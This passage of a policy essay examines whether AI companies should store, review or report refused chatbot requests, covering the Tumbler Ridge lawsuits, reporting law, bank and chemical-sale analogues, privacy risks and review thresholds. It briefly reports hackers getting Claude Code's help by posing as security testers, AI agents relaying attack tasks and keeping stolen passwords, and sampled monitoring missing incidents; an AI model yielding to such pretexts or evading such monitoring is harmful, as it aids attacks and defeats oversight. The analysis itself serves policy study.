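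The argument among OpenAI's staff is better evidence than the attack itself because it took place eight months earlier, so hindsight can't explain why some of them wanted to call the police. A dozen people cannot debate thousands of accounts a week, so cases that divided the staff this way were probably uncommon. Reporting every account that several trained reviewers wanted to report might therefore have added only a modest number of referrals. We still don't know how many of the account holders were harmless.

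British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested the claim. No one can know whether the police would have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had told them.

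### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI now publishes some information on how often it contacts the police. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post of October 30 covered in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is about two a day from a service with more than a billion users, so the threshold for referral is evidently still high.

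OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories in support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. But as Rijo points out, OpenAI does not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

The other case concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. Those dates put his arrest around June 20, so the referral seems to fall outside the quarter it is meant to illustrate.

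The lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had refused, played along with a story or encouraged him. Trying again after a refusal suggests more determination than taking part in a long role-play in which the chatbot supplied half the ideas. A referral should therefore include both sides of the conversation.

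OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing what happens after its referrals. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police considered worth pursuing.

Anthropic's best-known referral concerned hacking. In November 2025 the company announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It said it had banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The hackers got much of Claude's help by claiming to do legitimate security testing, so the evidence came largely from requests Claude had agreed to. Anthropic does not appear to publish a count of its referrals over threats of violence.

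The police can also request information from the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received ten and disclosed data in response to one. These requests are a poor substitute for referrals because the police can only ask about someone they already suspect, but they give stored refusals a use even when the company suspects nothing.

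### What the law allows and requires

American law mostly lets companies decide whether to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids firms that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing the contents of those messages. An emergency exception allows but does not oblige a firm to disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay".

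The Act's wording also favours using imminence as the test for reporting. A company that thinks a user may attack someone next year has a credible worry but a weaker case for calling it an emergency. The Act defines government bodies as American ones only, which may be why the Brazilian case went through the FBI.

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI cited it as a reason to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, but Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not apply, it would not prevent a company from reporting a danger that is credible but distant. Other privacy laws and the company's own promises to its users might still prevent such a report.

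A provider that learns of an apparent offence related to sexual material involving children must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and enticing a child. A provider may report an offence that is only planned or imminent, but does not have to. The law does not require companies to search for offences, partly because a company that searches on the government's orders may count as its agent, and the Constitution might then require a warrant.

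The lawsuits ask the courts to create a reporting duty for violence as well. Families filed the first seven in April 2026, alleging negligence and a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued separately, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

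The closest precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI argues that it has no such special duty. Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026), explains that under current law a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma, another law professor, adds that therapists, unlike AI companies, are trained to assess threats and answer to a licensing system. That is a reason to doubt the companies' judgement, but it could equally support requiring them to pass hard cases to someone better qualified.

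Canada may legislate before the courts decide. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). One advocate quoted in the article says the bill's effect depends on details still to be worked out. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. The government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, tabled in October, lists the protection against unreasonable search among the rights engaged (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). A duty to hand private conversations to the police would directly engage that protection.

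### Older systems that report attempts

Banks, chemical sellers and internet companies already report unsuccessful attempts, so their experience is the best guide to the effects that a duty to report refused requests might have.

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. The rule covers attempted transactions, so a bank that turns a customer away may still have to report the attempt. The Treasury received about 4.6 million of these reports from banks and other firms in the 2023 fiscal year.

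In 2017, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, according to a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If that rate held at all 19 banks, about 1 alert in 625 led to a follow-up. The institute wants lighter rules, and its measure leaves out cases where investigators search the database of reports without contacting the bank. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further.

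Banks can face very large penalties for failing to report suspicious activity, but no comparable penalty for filing a useless report. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, partly because it had left most of its transactions unmonitored. After the authorities punished two American banks, AmSouth and Riggs, for failing to report, annual filings by banks rose from about 288,000 in 2003 to about 523,000 in 2005. Other rules were also changing then, but many bankers said they were filing to protect themselves.

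The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, on chemicals that can be made into explosives, covers a situation closer to a refused AI request. A shop or online marketplace may refuse a suspicious sale, and must report it within 24 hours whether or not the sale goes through. The regulation lists warning signs, such as a customer who cannot plausibly explain what the chemical is for or who insists on paying a large sum in cash.

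There appears to be no published EU-wide total of these reports, and no figure for how many proved useful. The effect of penalties is also hard to judge, because each country sets its own. Some reports are known to have worked. In 2015, under an earlier version of the rules, a shop near Frankfurt reported a couple who had bought several litres of hydrogen peroxide under a false name, and the police found a pipe bomb at their home.

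This system is easier to run than one for chatbots because it covers a short list of substances and the customer has tried to obtain one of them. Someone who asks a chatbot about hydrogen peroxide may only want to know how it bleaches hair. A shop assistant can also ask a question and watch the customer's reaction before deciding whether to report.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 20.5 million reports in 2024, most of them from technology companies. OpenAI filed 126,597 in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. That is about 700 a day, compared with about two a day for its other referrals. Images of abuse are easier to confirm than violent intentions, so a low threshold for reporting them does less damage than a low threshold for reporting conversations about violence.

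Even so, many reports do not help police catch an offender. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2024 Stanford University study by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, found that officers struggle to tell which reports need urgent attention, often because companies leave out important details. It cites an estimate that 5% to 8% of reports lead to an arrest. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged that 48% of them did not describe a crime under German law.

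A large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million after that. These are small sums for the biggest firms. There is little evidence on whether the fines change how much companies report, and reputation may matter more.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how heavier fines for failing to report money laundering can leave the authorities knowing less. In his model, a bank sees how suspicious each transaction is, but is never certain that it is money laundering. The government sees only which transactions the bank reports, and uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. It fines the bank if it later discovers money laundering that the bank did not report.

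In a simplified model, filing a report costs the bank c, and the expected fine for failing to report a launderer is F. The bank then saves money by reporting anyone whose probability of laundering exceeds c ÷ F. A higher fine lowers that threshold.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers. It estimates that the probability of money laundering is 30% for 100 of them, 3% for 1,000, 0.3% for 10,000 and 0.01% for the remaining 88,900, so there are about 99 launderers. A report costs $100 to file, and the police can investigate 100 reports, which they pick at random.

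| Expected fine for each launderer missed | Bank reports anyone above | Reports | Launderers among them | Launderers the police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 60 | 5 or 6 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 90 | about 1 |
| $10 million | 0.001% | 100,000 | 99 | probably none |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every customer, so the police learn no more than if it had reported nobody. The bank also has no reason to spend money on monitoring its customers, since its reports no longer depend on what it finds. A fine that is too low is just as bad, because the bank then reports nobody.

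Takáts proposes lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000, and the bank would go back to reporting only the 100 most suspicious customers, even with an expected fine of $10,000. Takáts found American evidence consistent with the model, but that evidence does not show that fines caused the flood of reports.

The example exaggerates the problem because it assumes the police choose reports at random. If a bank graded its reports by urgency, the police could start with the most urgent. An AI company could also grade its reports, or attach the whole conversation to each one. But a company that feared being sued over any case it graded too low would have a reason to mark everything urgent.

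If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win, the damages would work like Takáts's fine. A company would pay for failing to report an attacker but, as long as it acted in good faith, would probably pay nothing for reporting harmless people. OpenAI makes two referrals a day, which is so far from reporting everyone that Takáts's model is compatible with a moderate increase. The model is still a reason to avoid very large penalties for failing to report one attacker, and to avoid any rule that made each refusal reportable. If ChatGPT received a billion prompts a day and refused 2.3% of them, such a rule would produce 23 million reports a day, more than NCMEC receives in a year.

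### A lower or a higher threshold?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police know things the company doesn't. They may be able to check whether someone has a record of violence or has recently bought a gun. Suppose a company refers 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of planning an attack, and a check of police records finds worrying information on 75% of those planning an attack and 1.5% of the others. The police would then have about 22 people to visit, seven or eight of whom would be planning an attack. They would miss two or three attackers and would hold the names and private conversations of 990 people who had planned nothing.

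The requirement that a threat be imminent looks particularly hard to defend after Tumbler Ridge. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so even an accurate reading of the conversations in June 2025 might not have revealed an imminent plan. The police can also do more about a danger that is months away than one that is minutes away. A company also has its own reason to wait, because customers may leave a service they think reports on them.

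OpenAI has defended its restraint by saying that alerting the authorities more widely could cause unintended harm. Reports can harm innocent people. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father who had photographed his young son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the picture, the company reported him, and the police investigated. They cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. Mistakes would probably be more common with conversations about violence, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

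People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect the company to tell the police. Kitson reports this concern, along with Chinmayi Sharma's warning that monitoring tools could flag members of minority groups more often. The size of either effect is unknown. If most of those who stopped were distressed but harmless, they would lose a source of support, and the company could no longer direct the few dangerous ones towards help.

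Kitson reports the view of Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist, a scientist and someone planning a real crime. Barez argues that only patterns of behaviour across several sessions can reveal a credible threat. By that standard, a company might report a user who names a target, takes steps outside the conversation and keeps trying after refusals, with the refusals as supporting evidence. If an account falls short of that standard, the company can still warn or ban the user without involving the authorities.

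Kitson describes proposals to move the decision from the company to independent bodies, which would assess threats and manage what the police receive without revealing who the user is. Such a body could employ people trained to assess threats, compare cases from several AI companies, and ask the police what happened in those cases. It would also be free of two of the pressures that distort the company's judgement, the fear of losing customers and the fear of being sued. But it would add a step to urgent cases, and people at one more organisation would read the conversations.

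## What does keeping refused requests cost in privacy?

The people who made refused requests bear most of the privacy risk of storing them. A curious employee, a thief, an opposing lawyer or the company's next owner may later read what they typed, next to a label marking it as suspect.

### What companies keep now

Companies normally keep a refusal for as long as the rest of the conversation, and often keep flagged conversations longer. For personal accounts, the main rules are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Europe privacy policy*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Microsoft states a retention period of 18 months for its Copilot chatbot.

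| Personal accounts | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No fixed limit if OpenAI bans the content or the account | Authorised staff and contractors, to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or (unless the user opts out) improve models |
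| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Designated safety staff, for flagged chats |
| Gemini | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; temporary chats 72 hours | Up to 3 years for chats a person has reviewed | Staff and contractors, for safety and quality |
| Copilot | 18 months, or until the user deletes them | Unclear | Staff, for suspected violations |

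Google keeps reviewed chats even after users delete them, although it disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. Human reviewers may also see chats from users who have turned off the history setting, because Google still uses those chats to protect its users and the public.

Anthropic may keep the scores for five years longer than the text, so it can end up with scores that nobody can check against what the person wrote. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks policy changes, Anthropic may also use flagged chats to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training.

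Businesses can get stricter terms, called "zero data retention", under which the AI company promises not to store prompts or replies once it has answered. Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's guide for programmers both list exceptions.

| Business services | Usual terms | What the company may keep under the strictest standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Text and classifier results for up to 30 days | Images flagged as possible child abuse; flagged text from particular customers, after written notice |
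| Anthropic | Text for 30 days on its most capable models | Flagged text for up to 2 years, and classifier results |
| Microsoft | A sample of text when its systems flag possible misuse | Automatic alerts, without human review |
| Google | Text for as long as the customer's administrator chooses | Text for up to 72 hours when history is off |

Anthropic's exception covers the conversations most likely to embarrass someone. A hospital could sign a no-retention contract and still find that Anthropic had kept the exchange in which a doctor asked about lethal doses. OpenAI's exception for text is narrower. It lets OpenAI withdraw the no-retention promise only after warning the customer in writing, and only when that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

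Microsoft's terms have been harder to follow. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a customer, Simon (2025), noticed that Microsoft had removed from its privacy page a sentence about storing all prompts for up to 30 days, and asked what had replaced it. Microsoft has since described a system that may capture a sample of prompts and replies when it detects a possible violation.

### Where stored conversations have ended up

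Employees and contractors read some chats as part of their jobs. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot often saw names, phone numbers and other identifying details. Employees can also misuse their access. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of private videos belonging to at least 81 women. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. OpenAI logs all access to users' content, and Anthropic keeps a log that its reviewers cannot alter, but such logs only help to catch snooping after it has happened.

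Chat logs have also leaked. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but others may have found it first.

Courts can override a company's promise to delete. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to save new chats ended that September, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The newspaper was looking for copied articles, and the users were not parties to the case. The preservation order did not cover business customers with no-retention contracts.

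Police can ask for the records of one person or of everyone who looked something up. After a fatal arson in Denver in 2020, officers got a warrant for the Google accounts that had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The results led them to three teenagers. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the officers had acted in good faith. The officers' search would have found nothing if Google had kept no log, which is an argument for keeping one. But police could serve a similar warrant on an AI company for every user whose requests about arson its model had refused.

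In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known case of American investigators using a warrant to ask OpenAI who had written particular prompts. The prompts were harmless. The suspect had mentioned them to an undercover agent, and investigators wanted them only to identify him.

A company can also sell its records or lose control of them in bankruptcy. Character.AI, whose users confide in invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In December, Character.AI said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform and would also receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18. The sale still needed court approval. OpenAI's European policy allows it to transfer personal data in a sale or bankruptcy.

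### A file of mostly wrong suspicions

A file of refused requests records what people wanted to know, as an ordinary chat log does, but it adds a judgement that they should not have asked. That judgement is weak evidence of what most of them intended. The Beam report measured a 2.3% refusal rate on everyday prompts. At that rate, if refusals fall at random, someone who sends 200 harmless prompts in a month has about a 99% chance of entering the file.

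A file of classifier flags would be smaller, but most of the flags would still be wrong. In the example of a service with a billion conversations a day, the classifier wrongly flagged 500,000 and rightly flagged 9,000. The number of flags on file at any time is the daily number multiplied by the number of days the company keeps each flag.

| Company keeps each flag for | Harmless conversations on file | Harmful conversations on file |
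|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 million | 270,000 |
| 2 years | 365 million | 6.6 million |
| 7 years | 1.3 billion | 23 million |

Precision is 1.8% in every row, but a leak from the seven-year file would expose about 85 times as many innocent conversations as a leak from the 30-day file.

Sorting also makes the records more dangerous. A thief who stole a general log would have to search through recipes and homework for blackmail material, while a file of refusals already gathers many of the questions about drugs, sex, suicide and violence. A hostile reader could also use the label without the context. In a custody dispute, "flagged: poisons" would sound damning even if the parent who asked was a toxicologist or was worried about a garden plant.

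### What European law limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which almost certainly includes a flag on someone's account. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a user could probably ask to see how a classifier labeled their chats.

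The purpose limitation rule requires a company to collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Google's stated purposes include detecting abuse and security risks, so a safety log is not a problem in itself. Using flagged chats to train a general model is harder to defend than using them to improve a safety classifier.

A log kept mainly for the police has a weaker legal basis. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot in principle claim a "legitimate interest" in collecting data to help prevent and prosecute crimes, because that is unrelated to its business. It would need another basis, such as a legal duty. Under the GDPR's preamble, though, a company may report signs of a possible crime in individual cases. Together, the ruling and the preamble suggest that an AI company may store flags to protect its own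 service and occasionally refer one to the police, but may not build an archive for investigators.

Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs, and a related rule limits how long it may keep them. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning the faces of everyone who entered certain shops to find a few people whom courts had barred. Faces get stricter protection than most chats, but the objection to examining everyone to find a few applies to chats too. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could not keep records of people's release from debt for three years when the public register deleted them after six months. An AI company that kept flags for seven years would have to explain why it still needed them in the later years.

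Article 10 lets a company process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. It is less clear when a suspicion counts as such data. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that information about criminal proceedings counts even if the offence was never proven, and British law expressly includes alleged offences. Spain's regulator went further in 2022 by fining Amazon's delivery business €2 million in a case about asking drivers to prove they had no criminal record.

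A label such as "attempted fraud" on a named account could therefore fall under Article 10, while "chemistry" probably would not. If the article applies, the company needs specific legal authorisation, and a general interest in safety is not enough. That gives companies a reason to label refusals by topic and leave accusations of crime to someone who has examined the case.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to drivers whom Uber had cut off for suspected fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. In the same year the EU's Court of Justice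 held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A reviewer who approved every ban a classifier proposed would give an AI company little protection under this rule.

No court appears to have decided whether losing a chatbot account is a significant enough effect. The loss probably matters more to a programmer who needs the account for work than to someone who uses it for recipes. Regulators have mostly examined other aspects of chatbots. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over its use of data for training, transparency, age checks and handling of a data breach. OpenAI contested the fine in court. No European regulator appears to have ruled on how long a company may keep a refused request, or on whether a safety flag falls under Article 10.

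### Do people stop asking?

People may avoid legitimate questions if they expect someone to keep and judge what they ask. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles over 32 months. The articles' subjects matched terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had listed for monitoring social media. Penney estimated that views fell by almost 30% immediately after the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance, and views, which had been rising, began a longer-term decline. Comparison groups of articles on other subjects did not show the same drop.

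The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism, so some decline by June would have been likely anyway. Fighting in Gaza had also caused a large spike in views of the article on Hamas, but Penney still found a drop after removing that article. Page counts don't show who stopped reading or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's index of search popularity to compare 282 terms across 11 countries. They first asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the American government. In an early version of the paper, the terms rated riskiest fell by about 2.2 points on the index, which runs from 0 to 100. This is a much smaller effect than Penney found. Comparing terms by their rated risk makes the drop harder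 to explain by a general change in search habits, but some people may have moved to a search engine they trusted more.

Sören Preibusch, then a researcher at Microsoft, found in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) that interest in privacy rose after the disclosures but soon faded, with little lasting change in behavior. Preibusch mainly studied whether people took steps to protect themselves, whereas the other two studies measured whether people avoided particular subjects, which they could do without taking such steps. Together, the three studies suggest some deterrence, but its size and duration are uncertain.

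Evidence about AI users is thinner. In *It's a Fair Game, or Is It?* (2024), Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that they weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, but often misunderstood how the systems handled their data. So few interviews can't show how often people avoid asking a question. OpenAI could measure this directly. It announced looser criteria for alerting the police in February 2026, and it can compare the number of questions on sensitive subjects before and after the announcement.

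Even a small deterrent effect would fall mostly on harmless people. If 1 in 10,000 people who ask about poisons means harm, and learning that refused requests are logged deters 5% of harmful and harmless people alike, logging turns away about 10,000 harmless people for each harmful one. Some of the harmless people will find the answer elsewhere, but others may be suicidal or worried about a child who has swallowed something.

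### What detection loses when a company keeps less

If a company stores only labels, a leak reveals less because it doesn't include the users' questions. But the company can then no longer tell related refusals from unrelated ones, and a user who appeals can't cite the text as evidence. Deleting the label together with the text would avoid Anthropic's situation, where scores are kept for five years after the text needed to check them is gone.

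Short retention deletes most of the innocent material before anyone can misuse it, but it can also delete evidence that investigators later need. A 30-day limit would have preserved the record of the refused plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, which became useful to OpenAI's investigators about two weeks later. But it would have erased the transcript of the break-in that Anthropic found seven months afterwards. The Tumbler Ridge conversations might have survived, because OpenAI had already flagged them and banned the account.

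These cases favour keeping most conversations for a short period and the few that a reviewer has confirmed for longer. Deleting a flag as soon as a reviewer clears it would protect innocent users further, but the company would lose the examples of false alarms that it needs to improve its detectors. It could keep a small sample of them with the account details removed.

Separated access lets software analyse conversations that the AI company's staff cannot read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed such a system in August. The customer holds the text or the keys to it. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a problem, while the customer sees the full alert and can share the text in an appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then requiring business users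 of its most capable models to accept 30 days of storage.

Anthropic announced a similar design two weeks later, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 businesses. Its software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen passwords and attempts to develop weapons, and sends its findings to the customer's own staff. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain neither prompts nor replies. As an example of what a check on single requests could miss, Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent passed attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

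These systems weaken detection less than deleting everything would, because they can still connect requests over time. The customer's security staff may also know at once that an apparent attack was a planned test. But the customer may be the culprit. An alert about the Turkish company building a platform to manipulate Malaysian elections would have gone to the people responsible. A category and a severity alone might justify suspending the account, but would give the AI company little basis for judging an appeal. Microsoft warns that its own detection may be less accurate when no person reviews the content.

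OpenAI's system does not extend this protection to personal ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone with a personal account has no security department to receive the alert, so either the AI company or an outsider has to review it. The company could use automated checks with no human reader, but it would then be acting on the classifier's output alone.

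Summarizing conversations across many users is another way to protect individuals' privacy. Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to extract the subject of each conversation, groups similar ones and describes each group without personal details. It discards groups with too few people. An analyst can then see that hundreds of accounts are producing the same kind of spam without reading their chats. But discarding small groups also removes a lone poisoner's requests, so the method suits coordinated abuse much better than individual threats. For safety investigations, Anthropic can also link Clio's results back to accounts, which can help it find some individual threats but gives up some of the privacy.

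Telling users about a flag and letting them appeal it would let them correct the record, though the company would still hold as much information about them. A novelist who learned of a flag could explain that the request was for a book. But the same notice would tell an attacker which request had triggered the classifier, and could warn a suspect before the police arrive. A company could limit both problems by delaying the notice, or by giving the topic of the flagged request but not the rule it triggered. At present, users mostly learn they are under suspicion when the company warns, pauses or bans them. If a flag leads to none of these, the person can stay on file for years without knowing there is anything to contest.

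## What rule should decide what is logged, reviewed or reported?

A company can decide what to do about a refusal, block or flag by comparing the good that acting would do if the case is harmful with the damage it would do if the person is innocent. Call the benefit of acting on a harmful case B, the cost of acting on an innocent case C, and the probability that the case is harmful p. On average, acting brings a benefit of p × B and a cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when:

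p > C ÷ (B + C)

If C is 1 and B is 50, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The company should then act on any case with more than a 2% chance of real harm, even though nearly all the cases just above the threshold would be innocent. When 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a signal needs a likelihood ratio of about 200 to raise the chance of harm to 2%, but the best ratio for a refusal in the protein test was 11.5.

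### A threshold for each action

The table applies the formula to four actions. All the values are assumptions. A cost of 1 stands for one needless review, which takes five minutes of a reviewer's time and intrudes on an innocent person's privacy.

| Action | C | B | Act above | Earlier example that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store a label for 30 days | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02% | One refusal in the first protein test (0.04%) |
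| Human review | 1 | 50 | 2% | Five independent refusals (9%) |
| Ban | 100 | 300 | 25% | Five refusals about one poison, plus a link to a banned account (29%) |
| Referral to the police | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | None of the refusal examples |

With these values, a single refusal justifies only a label. If reviewers miss half of the harmful cases, the benefit of a review (B) falls from 50 to 25, and the threshold for a review rises to about 4%.

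When there is time, the company should review an account before banning it, even if the account has passed the threshold for a ban, because a review is a small burden compared with a mistaken ban. If 100 accounts each have a 29% chance of being harmful, banning them all without review would bring an expected net benefit of 1,600 (29 × 300 − 71 × 100). If a reviewer first cleared 80% of the innocent users and marked 90% of the harmful ones for a ban, the net benefit would be about 6,300, even after subtracting 100 for the reviews.

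Harsher actions don't always need more evidence, because the evidence needed also depends on how much harm the action would prevent. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first. If a ban does little to stop someone planning violence, a referral to the police could be justified at a lower probability than a ban. For spam, a ban could be justified at a lower probability than a referral, since a ban stops much of the harm and the police would probably do nothing.

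The severity of the possible harm can change the threshold a lot. If the company valued preventing a killing at 99,000, the threshold for a referral would fall from 50% to 1%, and it would report up to 99 innocent people for each attacker. That assumes the police would always prevent the attack. If they prevented one in ten, B would be 9,900 and the threshold would be about 9%. C would also grow with the number of referrals, because needless ones take police time away from the rest.

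The formula also allows a benefit to one person to offset a harm to another, which many people would reject on moral grounds when the harm is a visit from armed officers. A company could respect this objection by using the formula to choose whom to review, but requiring specific evidence about the person, such as a named target, before any referral.

The company may also misjudge B and C, because it doesn't bear most of the harm to victims or to people it wrongly reports. Publishing its thresholds, at least in broad terms, would let outsiders challenge them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI's incident plans include escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The institute found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

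### When there are too few reviewers

If a team can't read every case above the threshold, it has to raise the threshold. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 cases a day, and the company's systems produce three groups of flags, all above the 2% review threshold.

| Flags a day | Share that are harmful | Harmful cases | Harmful cases the team finds if it starts with the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 80 | 80 |
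| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 2.5% | 1,250 | 0 |

If the team starts with the cases most likely to be harmful, it reads all of the first group and 800 of the second and finds 120 harmful cases, assuming it recognises every one. If it read flags in order of arrival, it would find about 27. When cases differ in severity, the team should rank them by probability times benefit, so that a 3% chance of a planned killing comes before a 40% chance of spam.

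The limit on staff has raised the real threshold from 2% to 5%. One more reviewer could read 96 cases a day and find about five more harmful ones, which is worth the cost on the assumed values. A company that doesn't hire that reviewer has made a budget decision and shouldn't present the higher threshold as a judgement about risk.

Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because most of the harmful cases are in the third group and reading everything would take about 540 shifts a day. A second automatic check would help more, as would a mild response that needs no reviewer, such as a warning.

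Some companies can also reduce the amount of material coming in for review. Anthropic did so in April when it froze changes to its training environments. It then required each repaired environment to pass a new review before training on it resumed. Companies can do this with material they make themselves, but not with requests from the public.

### Finding out whether a log works

A company can only get a value for p in the formula by measuring. It can estimate precision by reading a random sample of flagged cases. If 20 of 400 are harmful, precision is about 5%, with a sampling error range of roughly 3% to 8%.

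Missed cases are harder to count. If someone read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or a million a day on a service with a billion daily conversations. Sampling conversations that scored just below the limit for a flag is more efficient. If a million conversations a day fall in that band and 10 of a random 2,000 are harmful, the company is missing about 5,000 a day in that band, with a plausible range of 2,400 to 9,200.

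Such a sample won't reveal harmful conversations that the classifier scored as clearly innocent. To find those, the company needs cases it learns about in other ways, such as through a tip from journalists or a request from the police. It can then check whether its log had flagged them.

A sample good enough to estimate how often something happens can still be likely to miss a particular event. Before the break-ins of July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a random sample covers 5% of transcripts, it has a 95% chance of missing an incident that appears in only one.

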